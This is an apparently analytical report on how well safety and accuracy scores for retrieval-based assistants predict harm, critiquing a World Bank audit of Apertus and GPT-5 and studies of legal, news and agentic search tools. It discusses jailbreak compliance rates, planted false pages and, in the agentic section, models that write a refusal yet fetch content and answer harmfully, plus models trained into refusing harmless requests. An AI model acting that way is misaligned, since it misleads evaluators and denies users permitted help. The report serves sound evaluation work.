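### Harmful requests

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each system complied with. The brackets contain 95% intervals.

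| Test and judge | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, official classifier | 2.19% (1.07–4.45) | 0.00% (0.00–1.18) |
| HarmBench, second judge | 12.81% (9.49–17.06) | 0.31% (0.06–1.76) |
| JailbreakBench | 0.00% (0.00–3.70) | 0.00% (0.00–3.70) |
| StrongREJECT, score above 0 | 5.43% (3.41–8.50) | 1.92% (0.88–4.11) |

The tie on JailbreakBench is weak evidence that the systems are equally safe. With only 100 requests, a result of zero is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%.

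On StrongREJECT, 17 of Apertus's 313 answers scored above 0, compared with six of GPT-5's. Apertus's mean score over all requests was 0.037, which implies an average of about 0.68 for those 17 answers, so most of them were probably useful to the person asking.

None of the requests was adapted to the World Bank documents, which will rarely contain the answer to a harmful question. The test is therefore closest to the random-article condition in RAG-Safety-Bench. In one example from Dandapani and colleagues, GPT-5 declined to write a false story about a politician partly because the retrieved committee minutes did not mention the events. The results are weak evidence of what either system would do if its documents contained a harmful answer, such as the toxic dose in the hospital's staff sheet.

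### Answers that the classifier could not read

HarmBench's official classifier accepts only a limited amount of text, and Apertus often wrote more than that. The classifier returned an error on 152 of Apertus's 320 answers (47.5%) and flagged seven of the 168 it judged.

Dandapani and colleagues define the attack success rate as the number of harmful answers divided by the number scored. By that definition, the rate should be

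7 / 168 ≈ 4.2%

The published figure of 2.19% is 7/320, and its interval also matches a total of 320, so it appears that the 152 errors were counted as safe answers.

Even 4.2% is probably too low for the assistant as a whole, because it covers only the shorter answers. A refusal may take two sentences, while a harmful article takes several paragraphs, so the missing answers are likely to be harmful more often. The team also had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judge all 320 answers with the classifier's own prompt, so we can check whether they are.

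| Answers counted | Judge | Flagged | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, with errors counted as safe | Official classifier | 7 | 320 | 2.2% |
| Those the classifier could read | Official classifier | 7 | 168 | 4.2% |
| Those the classifier could read | Llama 3.3 | 10 | 168 | 6.0% |
| Those the classifier could not read | Llama 3.3 | 31 | 152 | 20.4% |
| All | Llama 3.3 | 41 | 320 | 12.8% |

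Llama 3.3 flagged the answers that the first judge left unlabelled more than three times as often as the others. The two judges disagreed on only five of the 168 answers that both labelled, so the difference between 2.19% and 12.81% comes almost entirely from the missing labels. Without the second judge, the team could have concluded only that the rate was between 2.2%, if all the unlabelled answers were safe, and 49.7%, if all were harmful.

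On HarmBench, Apertus is 2.19 percentage points behind GPT-5 when the official classifier judges the responses, and 12.50 points behind when Llama 3.3 does. The researchers describe Llama 3.3 as the main judge in their methods, but they report the official classifier's result in their abstract.

But some of the flagged answers gave little help. The researchers read the seven that the official classifier had flagged and found two clear failures, both false stories about real politicians. The other five were partial answers or mixed in World Bank text. Llama 3.3 also flagged an answer to a request about buying undisclosed software flaws, although the printed part of that answer mostly summarises the World Bank's procurement rules. A graded score would show how many of the 41 answers were dangerous.

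### The comparison with Apertus alone

Dandapani and colleagues compare their 2.19% with a published rate of 31.9% for Apertus alone, and call the difference an order-of-magnitude drop. If they had used the 4.2% score instead, the rate would have fallen to about an eighth of the published one, and with the 12.81% score only to two fifths.

The 31.9% also seems to be the wrong baseline. The researchers describe it as the rate for direct requests, meaning requests without a jailbreak. But according to figures in *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on the successor models, it is the older 70-billion-parameter model's average over direct requests and human-written jailbreaks. The rates for these two kinds of request can differ widely. The new 8-billion-parameter model complied with 1.3% of direct requests and 31.5% of jailbreaks. Its average was 26.5%, which implies that jailbreaks have about five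 sixths of the weight in the average. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the original models, also lists the two rates separately.

The audit appears to have used direct HarmBench requests. If so, the comparison is between the assistant's rate on direct requests and the model's average rate on a set made up mostly of jailbreaks. Part or all of the drop could then be because direct requests are easier to refuse.

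The assistant could even be less safe than the model alone. If the older model complied with only 1% or 2% of direct requests, the assistant's 12.81% rate would be a large increase, consistent with An and colleagues' finding that retrieval can make models less safe. This is only a possibility, because the 1.3% figure comes from a newer and smaller model. The team could test it by sending the same 320 requests to Apertus without documents and using Llama 3.3 to judge the answers.

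It is also unclear which safeguards the team tested. The introduction mentions refusal classifiers as part of UNICC's system, but the recommendations include adding one in front of the model.

### Empty responses from GPT-5

GPT-5 returned an empty response to 11.6% of the HarmBench requests, 11.0% of the JailbreakBench requests and 28.8% of the StrongREJECT requests. Apertus returned none. The StrongREJECT judge treated an empty response as a refusal, so each one scored 0. In the other two tests, the researchers labelled empty responses "ambiguous" but still counted them as safe when calculating the attack success rate.

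On StrongREJECT, about 90 of GPT-5's 313 responses were empty. Leaving them out changes its rate from 6/313 to

6 / 223 ≈ 2.7%

This 2.7% is still half of Apertus's 5.43%, so GPT-5 probably did better for other reasons too. But the estimate assumes the missing answers would have been like the rest, which nobody checked.

Dandapani and colleagues interpret the empty responses as a form of refusal but don't establish what caused them. If a safety filter blocked the answer, it would probably do so again. But if the model reached its output limit while reasoning, or the connection failed, a second attempt might produce a harmful answer. The hospital should resend these requests and separately report any responses that are still empty. Even if a filter works reliably, a patient who asks about self-harm would see a blank screen instead of a helpline number.

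### Questions outside the documents

The team used two kinds of out-of-scope question. The 200 off-topic questions came from TriviaQA, after a filter removed any that mentioned the World Bank or similar institutions. The 496 borderline questions were about development projects and looked answerable. A language model wrote them by extracting claims from a document, altering them and asking about the altered versions. The team then searched the whole corpus with three embedding models and kept a question only if a judge found no answer in any of the results.

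| Questions declined | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic | 35.0% (28.7–41.8) | 86.5% (81.1–90.6) |
| Borderline | 22.6% (19.1–26.5) | 72.2% (68.1–75.9) |

An answer from memory counts as a failure even if it is true, because UNICC treats every out-of-scope answer as potentially unsafe. The test therefore measures whether the assistant stays within its scope, a stricter standard than avoiding false statements.

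Apertus did make false statements, though. Asked about a character in a British sitcom, it wrote that the documents didn't give the name, then invented one and wrote that this was "definitely" the name. Asked about a livestock project in Nigeria, it described a different Nigerian project and cited a real document. Dandapani and colleagues consider the second error more worrying because the answer looks as if it came from the corpus. That answer could even get a high grounding score, since the cited document may well support every claim about the other project.

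Apertus answered about two thirds of the trivia questions, which its documents did not cover, but scored 0 on nearly 95% of the StrongREJECT requests. A lack of relevant documents is therefore unlikely to be the main reason it gave so little harmful help. Its safety training or a filter probably played a larger part.

### Similar answers with different facts

For the factual questions, the team compared each answer with a reference answer in two ways. The similarity score uses an embedding model and is

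sim = (1 + cos) / 2

where cos measures how closely the two texts' lists of numbers point in the same direction. The formula makes scores look high, because even a cosine of 0, which means no similarity, becomes 50%. For correctness, GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model each judged whether the answer avoided contradicting the reference and whether it covered the main facts. An answer had to pass both checks, and the published rate is the average of the two judges.

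| | Apertus | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| One document: similarity | 90.6% | 92.0% |
| One document: correctness | 69.0% (62.1–75.2) | 84.7% (78.9–89.1) |
| Several documents: similarity | 94.0% | 94.6% |
| Several documents: correctness | 58.5% (50.1–66.4) | 85.7% (78.8–90.6) |

On the questions designed mainly to combine facts from several documents, the systems were 0.6 points apart on similarity and 27.2 points apart on correctness. Similarity was also misleading for Apertus alone. Its similarity score was higher on these questions than on the single-document ones (94.0% compared with 90.6%), although its correctness was lower (58.5% compared with 69.0%).

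For example, one question asked how much money three African countries had received under a climate programme. The correct amounts were $28 million for Madagascar, $5.4 million for Comoros and $125 million for Mozambique. Apertus attributed Comoros's $5.4 million to Madagascar and Mozambique's $125 million to Comoros, and made up a figure of $170 million for Mozambique. Nearly all the words in its answer match the reference, so the errors barely lower the similarity score.

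The figures from Dandapani and colleagues suggest that incomplete answers contributed more to the gap in correctness than such mix-ups, which they consider the main cause. In every comparison, each judge found that at least 81.6% of the answers did not contradict the reference, so contradictions can account for at most 18.4 points of Apertus's 41.5% failure rate on the multi-document questions. The remaining failures, more than half, must be answers that left out main facts. Leaving out a warning and stating a wrong dose are both dangerous, but hospital staff would fix them in different ways.

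### False premises

A patient might ask the hospital's assistant, "Since I can drink alcohol with this painkiller, how many tablets may I take?" A good answer would correct the assumption first. To test for this, the team took a true claim from a World Bank document, altered it slightly and put it in front of a question. For example, they changed "less" to "more" in the claim that new jobs in Bangladesh had shifted towards less productive sectors.

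Apertus corrected the false claim in 8 of the 110 plain questions. The researchers counted the claim as accepted in the other 102, a rate of 92.7% (interval 86.3–96.3%). GPT-5's acceptance rate was 81.8% with documents and 80.9% without.

"Accepted" is too strong a word for this score, which counts every response that did not correct the claim. In one example, GPT-5 replied that it could not answer because the documents did not mention the organisation in question. A refusal like this would count as accepting the falsehood, because the judge's instructions require a correction or content consistent with the true claim. The researchers don't report how many responses were refusals of this kind.

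The retriever may also have caused many of the failures. When the team asked the same 110 questions with the true claim, Apertus answered only 15 correctly. It corrected the false claim in 7 of those 15 questions, but in only 1 of the other 95. GPT-5 with documents answered 24 correctly and corrected the false claim in 11 of those. On the questions each system could answer, Apertus therefore accepted 53.3% of the false claims (30.1–75.2) and GPT-5 accepted 54.2% (35.1–72.1). These groups are small and contain mostly different questions, so they can't show that the systems are equally good at correcting users. But they suggest that Apertus's 92.7% acceptance rate largely reflects a failure to find or use the relevant information.

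GPT-5 answered 67.3% of the true versions correctly without documents, about three times as many as with them. It may have known the facts, or it may have repeated the true claim from the question, which often contains much of the answer. An instruction to rely on the documents would discourage both answering from memory and repeating the claim.

The team also added left- or right-leaning remarks to the false claims. Apertus corrected 10.9% of the claims with left-leaning remarks and 10.0% of those with right-leaning remarks, so there was no sign of political bias. But it corrected so few claims of either kind that the test could have detected only a fairly large difference.

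The researchers dropped 36 of the 146 suitable questions because Apertus had failed to respond to at least one version of each. They found no obvious pattern in the topics of the dropped questions. The audit treats missing data in three ways: it counts unread answers as safe, counts empty ones as safe or as refusals, and drops a question if any version got no response.

### How people checked the judges

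According to the main text, the team validated the judge in each part of the audit against one human annotator. According to an appendix, they did not do this for the harmful requests, but a later appendix describes such a check for Llama 3.3 on HarmBench. The most likely explanation is that nobody checked the three official judges, which produced all the other harm scores.

| Test | Judge | Answers checked | Agreement with the person |
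|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Llama 3.3 | 46 | 91.3% |
| HarmBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT | Official judges | None | – |
| Out-of-scope questions | GPT-4o | 80 | 87.5% |
| Factual questions, correctness | GPT-4o | 90 | 54.4% |
| Factual questions, correctness | Claude Sonnet | 90 | 58.9% |
| False premises, correction | GPT-4o | 96 | 91.7% |

In all four disagreements on HarmBench, Llama 3.3 had flagged an answer that the person considered safe, so 12.81% may be somewhat too high. The researchers oversampled flagged answers but don't say how many of the 46 were flagged. If half were, 19 of those 23 flags would have been right, and multiplying 12.81% by 19/23 would give about 10.6%. The person found no harmful answers among those that Llama 3.3 had passed, but a sample of about 23 could easily miss them.

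The check on out-of-scope questions allows a better correction because it sampled 40 responses that GPT-4o had labelled refusals and 40 that it had labelled answers. The human reviewer agreed with 33 of the refusal labels and 37 of the answer labels. If these error rates applied equally to both systems, the corrected refusal rates on off-topic questions would be about 34% for Apertus and 72% for GPT-5. The gap would shrink from 51.5 percentage points to about 39, which is still large.

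The correctness scores have much weaker support. Dandapani and colleagues say agreement is low because a question about several documents can have more than one good answer, and they advise against treating the scores as absolute. But the two judges also agreed with the person on only 66% and 63% of the labels for whether the system had refused, and those labels should not depend on the reference answer. The published false-refusal rates, under 5% for both systems, are therefore uncertain too.

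GPT-5 is probably still the more accurate system, since both judges scored it higher on both sets of questions. The size of its lead is much less certain. On the multi-document questions, it led by 36.0 points with GPT-4o as the judge and 18.4 with Claude Sonnet. On the single-document questions, it led by 21.2 points with GPT-4o and 10.0 with Claude Sonnet. GPT-4o may be stricter about missing details, or it may favour a model from its own company. The team could find out by having several people label the same answers without knowing which system wrote them.

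## How well the scores predict behaviour in use

The World Bank audit came before the assistant's public release, so its scores are in effect forecasts. They can be accurate only if the test questions resemble the ones people will ask, and if the tested system has the same documents, instructions and filters as the released one. Checking them also requires measuring errors or harm in real use without relying on the scores. At the hospital, a pharmacist could read a random sample of real conversations. If the judge that produced the scores labelled those conversations instead, it would repeat its mistakes, and the forecasts would look more accurate than they were.

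Neither RAG-Safety-Bench nor the World Bank audit compares its scores with what later happened to users. The closest studies measure how often commercial products give faulty answers to realistic questions. They can show which faults a score would have missed, but not how well the score predicts harm, because they did not track what happened to users either.

Serious harm may also be too rare for most operators to measure reliably. ChatEurope (2026), a joint project of European media organisations, runs a chatbot that answers only from a curated collection of news articles. It counted almost 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026. If one message in 1,000 to such a system asked for harmful help, and the system complied with 10% of those requests, it would give about nine harmful answers in 16 months. A version that complied half as often would give four or five. About one time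 in seven, the safer version would still give at least as many harmful answers as the other by chance.

Ordinary errors are easier to count, but only if the test includes the questions that cause them. The ChatEurope team found that its approach works when the articles contain the answer, but that many users want advice on their own situation, which news articles can't give. A test set written from the articles, as Baur and colleagues wrote theirs from their corpus, would include no such questions. The hospital should expect the same problem, since patients will ask about their own scar rather than scars in general.

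### Legal research tools

In 2023 and 2024, legal publishers advertised retrieval as a way to prevent invented answers. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three of these publishers' products with 202 legal questions. They registered the questions beforehand so that they could not select ones the tools got wrong, and they graded every answer by hand.

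An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to respond or gave a correct answer without citing anything. The last two columns of the table give hallucinations as a share of accurate and hallucinated answers combined, and the average answer length.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers | Words |
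|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% | 175 |

These results are for products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis has since released a newer version. The tools' advertising was wrong, but all three hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without documents, so retrieval probably helped.

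Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI would have looked equally good on hallucination rate alone. But Ask Practical Law AI searches only a publisher's practice guides and often gave no complete answer, which kept its errors down. Westlaw's longer answers explain some of its higher error rate. If Lexis+ AI made errors at the same rate per word but wrote 350 words, as Westlaw does, about 31% of its answers would contain an error, instead of 21%. That would close a little under half of the gap with Westlaw's 44%.

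A harm score would have caught almost none of these errors, since the questions were harmless, but a grounding score would have caught some. Westlaw's tool got a Supreme Court holding about fraudulent loans backwards, which a judge scoring the answer against the opinion should notice. Lexis+ AI, however, cited a Missouri case for a law against camping on state land without mentioning that the court had struck the law down in that case. Because the opinion describes the law, a judge might well mark the claim as supported.

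Citation scores have a similar gap. Magesh and colleagues saw Westlaw's tool repeat points from overruled cases without citing those cases, and suspect that the software suppresses citations to cases marked as bad law. If the software removed such a citation, a score that skipped uncited claims would improve even though the false statement stayed in the answer.

The tools did best on questions with a false premise, the kind on which Apertus did so badly. The scoring rules explain part of this difference. On these questions, Magesh and colleagues marked a tool correct if it replied that it had found no relevant sources, while the World Bank audit counted such replies as accepting the falsehood.

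The grading was reasonably consistent. A fourth person regraded 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85.4% of them (kappa 0.77). But the researchers wrote or chose the questions to probe known weaknesses, so the rates may not match those in a law firm. The damage an error does also depends on whether the lawyer opens the cited case.

### News answers in different tests and on different days

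The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a much larger test with the BBC for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The 30 core questions came from real audiences, and each prompt included an instruction to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was a problem in 31% of answers, accuracy in 20% and missing context in 14%.

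Across all questions, the assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 times (0.5%), so they would have scored nearly perfectly on false refusals, and also on harm. A grounding score should have caught many of the sourcing problems, such as claims that the cited page did not contain, but it could easily have missed others. For example, Gemini answered a question about Elon Musk with remarks from a satirical programme on Radio France and presented them as fact. The programme contained nearly those words, so a judge that had the transcript could have marked the claims as supported. Checking the citation would have worked better, because the link led to an unrelated newspaper video.

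The overall rate depends on the questions here too. 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant problem other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The judges also had a stake in the result, since broadcasters compete with the assistants for their audience. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 45% figure, which was by then more than a year old.

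A Polish repetition shows how poorly such a figure can predict the result of another test. In *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, Markowska (2026) reports that a readership research company asked three of the assistants 60 questions each. The table gives the share of answers with at least one significant problem.

| Assistant | EBU, 2025 | Poland, presented January 2026 |
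|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 57% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 55% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 25% |
| Copilot | 37% | – |
| All | 45% | 46% |

Markowska takes the matching totals as confirmation, but the rates for Gemini and ChatGPT each differ by 19 points, more than chance would easily produce with 60 questions. Anyone relying on the EBU's figures would have expected ChatGPT to do far better than Gemini in Polish, and it did not. Differences in language, questions, raters and model versions may all have contributed.

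The agreement on sourcing (31% and 27%) is weaker still. The Polish results list only "no sources" for Gemini, and the 27% matches the average of the other two assistants. Gemini therefore seems to have been left out of the 27% figure, although the EBU counted missing sources as a problem.

The share of faulty answers in the Polish test also varied by subject, from 33% for topics from national newspapers to 60% for topics from specialist magazines on subjects such as health, building and gardening. The hospital's questions are closer to the magazine topics, although its assistant would have leaflets to draw on.

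A chatbot can answer the same question differently from one day to the next. According to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put 22 questions to five chatbots every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. The answers were usually right. But when asked when England had last won a major football trophy, several models gave the correct year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others, so a test on a single day could have recorded either answer. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July.

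One of Gemini's errors would have been awkward for a grounding judge. To find how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026, it subtracted the July arrivals from the total up to 1 August:

14,526 − 2,316 = 12,210

Both figures were genuine and the subtraction was right, but the result, 12,210, wrongly included the arrivals on 1 August. No source states that number. A judge that accepts simple arithmetic might still pass it, and a judge that accepts only figures stated in a source would also fail correct calculations.

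Clinicians' ratings of medical assistants such as LiVersa have the same limit as the legal and news tests, because a rating doesn't show what a patient would do with the answer.

### Planted pages, private records and follow-up questions

A fixed list of single questions also leaves out several things that happen to a system in use, including tampering. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* describes a test by the rating company NewsGuard from shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026. NewsGuard asked about a baseless accusation against a Texas candidate in a video that someone had probably altered with AI. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation. After fact-checkers widely debunked the video, the same tools referred to the fact checks.

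The assistants could have scored badly one week and well the next because the web had changed. Their answers may not always be corrected, either. Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after Full Fact had written about them. The hospital controls its corpus, so an outsider would find it harder to plant a false page. The hospital should still test how the assistant handles a false page, because tests on a clean corpus can't show that.

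Private documents pose a different risk. Suppose a folder of patients' letters gets into the hospital's index, and someone asks who had a knee replacement last week. An accurate answer would earn full marks for grounding and correctness. A guard model might flag the answer if its list of hazards includes privacy, as WildGuard's does, but the answer alone doesn't show whether the asker had a right to the information. The hospital would have to test for such leaks directly, by planting invented records and checking whether any of their contents appear in answers.

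People also ask follow-up questions. After asking about a painkiller, a patient may write only "and with alcohol?", and a retriever that searches for those words alone could return a leaflet on drinking before surgery. Each question in the study of legal tools began a new conversation, so even that study could not detect such failures. Longer conversations don't always lead to bad answers. UA.News also reports that leading chatbots kept rejecting conspiracy theories about vote rigging when users repeatedly insisted on them.

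Documents and questions can also differ in language. The ChatEurope chatbot answers in all 24 official languages of the EU, but its articles appear in only seven. For at least 17 languages, it has to find material in another language and translate it. A hospital that tested its assistant only in the language of its leaflets would not know whether the assistant finds the right page for a patient who writes in Turkish, or whether it translates warnings correctly.

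### Systems that decide when to search

Most of the tests described so far give the model its documents. Many newer systems are agents, in which the model decides when to call tools such as web search. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examine that decision in *Before Retrieval Begins*. They cite a finding by Yu and colleagues (2025) that access to retrieval can make agents' answers more harmful, and ask what happens before the model has read anything.

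In one study, seven small open models received 296 harmful requests, each with the address of a real web page on the subject, and a tool that could fetch the page. The models could fetch the page or answer at once. GPT-4o then rated the final answers for harm. On 400 answers, its labels agreed with a person's 86% of the time (kappa 0.74).

If a model fetches the page for a share c of the requests, the overall share of harmful answers is

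H = c × h₁ + (1 − c) × h₀

where h₁ is the harmful share of the answers that follow a fetch and h₀ the harmful share of the others. An evaluator who looks only at what happens after a search measures h₁ and misses the second term. Mistral-7B shows how much that can matter. It fetched the page for only 7.8% of the requests but often answered harmfully from memory:

0.078 × 100% + 0.922 × 64.5% ≈ 67%

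In the table, all columns except the last give percentages of all requests.

| Model | Fetched the page | Harmful answer after fetching | Harmful answer without fetching | All harmful answers | Share of fetches with a written refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2 | 32.8 | 0.0 | 32.8 | 23.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3 | 42.2 | 0.0 | 42.2 | 11.5 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3 | 30.4 | 12.2 | 42.6 | 27.5 |
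| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6 | 54.4 | 1.4 | 55.7 | 43.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.8 | 7.8 | 59.5 | 67.2 | 0.0 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5 | 64.9 | 4.7 | 69.6 | 44.0 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9 | 78.0 | 0.7 | 78.7 | 46.6 |

Nawal and colleagues report that answers given without a fetch added 11.2 percentage points to the average across seven models. Mistral-7B alone accounts for about three quarters of that. The other six models average about 3 points, so for most of these models an evaluator who looked only at answers after a fetch would have missed little.

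The last column is more worrying for anyone who uses refusals as a safety score. In about a third of fetches, the model wrote a refusal in the same turn as it called the tool. For Mistral-Nemo, 46.6% of fetches came with a refusal and 86.8% ended in a harmful answer. These add up to 133.4%, so at least a third of its fetches had both. An evaluator who read only the first turn would have counted those as safe.

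On average, 74.5% of the answers after a fetch were harmful, but this doesn't measure the effect of retrieval. A model willing to help with a harmful request will tend to both fetch the page and answer, so many of those answers might have been harmful without the fetch. Running the same requests without the tool would show how much retrieval adds. The researchers also chose pages that supported the harmful request, which an ordinary search might not find. When they left out the page's address, six of the seven models made one up and called the tool for 16–58% of the requests.

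The models responded more to what the user wanted to do than to the topic. In 147 of the requests, the researchers replaced either the requested action or the topic with a neutral phrase. Replacing the action changed the fetch rate by 19 percentage points, compared with 8 for replacing the topic. When the request kept the harmful topic but had a protective or educational purpose, six models fetched the page almost every time. A test for the hospital should therefore include pairs of questions on the same topic, such as the poisoning question and one from a parent whose child has swallowed tablets. It should also record the assistant's searches as well as its final answer.

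### Whether the scores track general ability

Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general progress in AI as progress in safety. More capable models do better on most tests. If a safety score rises along with ability, a developer can announce a safer model without doing any work on safety. One way to check is to compare the safety score with general test results across many models. A strong correlation would mean that the score adds little to the general results.

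Correctness scores probably track general ability most closely, since general tests measure something close to answering questions correctly. Grounding seems less closely related to general ability. Across the seven models in the earlier table of FACTS results, the correlation between grounding and answering from memory is only about 0.1. But a correlation based on seven models has a wide margin of error, and memory for facts is only one kind of ability.

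Harm scores also only partly support the argument. Gemma-7B's low ability probably improved its score. Among the models that Nawal and colleagues tested, the smallest gave the fewest harmful answers and the largest gave the most. Among the five models in RAG-Safety-Bench, larger models tended to give fewer harmful answers. Refusal accuracy rose with size in one model family but not in another.

The charge of safetywashing therefore applies mainly to developers who present correctness as safety, and there is little evidence on the other scores. Ulurmak and Kurban also consider the relationship between capability and safety scores poorly understood, and recommend reporting the two separately. A score that tracks ability can still be useful, because a patient is safer if the assistant reads the dose correctly, whatever caused the improvement.

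### Comparing versions of one system

A score can be a poor forecast of harm and still show that an update has made a system worse. Suppose that the hospital runs the same questions through the old and the new version and labels the answers with the same judge. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both, the earlier formula for the observed rate gives

observed difference = true difference × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

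If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the change in its measured rate of unsafe answers is 0.75 times the true change. For example, if the true rate rises from 4% to 8%, the measured rate rises from 8% to 11%. Both measured rates are too high, but they correctly show an increase, and that increase is only a quarter smaller than the true one.

Using the same questions also makes the comparison more sensitive. Suppose that, out of 1,000 answers, the judge flags 45 that it passed before and passes 15 that it flagged before. The flagged share rises by 3 percentage points, which is almost four times the difference chance would typically produce. With two separate sets of 1,000 questions, the same rise would be only a little over twice the difference expected from chance. In an afternoon, staff can also read the 60 answers whose labels changed and see whether the increase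 is real.

They should first run the old version twice, because some of the 60 changes might have occurred without the new version. Full Fact's daily questions show that answers can change without any announced update. They also need to check whether the new version writes differently, because longer answers or a different tone can change the judge's error rates, and then the formula no longer holds.

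The test questions have to include harmless requests too. Nawal and colleagues trained their models on written refusals to see whether this would also make them fetch pages less often for harmful requests. The training worked well for three models. Mistral-Nemo's rate of fetching for harmful requests fell by 61.5 points, and it still fetched pages for nearly all harmless ones. But Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped fetching pages for harmless requests altogether, and a test with only harmful requests could have recorded that as an improvement.

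Omissions need a separate check because a grounding score does not detect them. The ChatEurope team started with the fastest model available, then switched to a slower one after finding that the answers left out details from the articles. Checking each answer against a list of required facts would have revealed the problem.

The BBC's repeat of its own news test is a real example of such a comparison. The EBU reports that the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The improvement is probably genuine, but the BBC and the EBU had adapted the method, and the second round used the free versions of the assistants, which the first apparently did not. The 37% also has a margin of error of about nine points, because 30 core questions put to four assistants produce at most 120 answers.

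A test that is too easy to rank the best systems can still detect when a system gets worse. Ulurmak and Kurban cite an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the leading models well. If the hospital's current assistant passes every question on a list, the list can't show that a new version is better, but any new failure will stand out. This stops working if staff adjust the prompt until the assistant passes those particular questions. They should reserve some questions only for the final check before an update, and replace them with new ones from real conversations.
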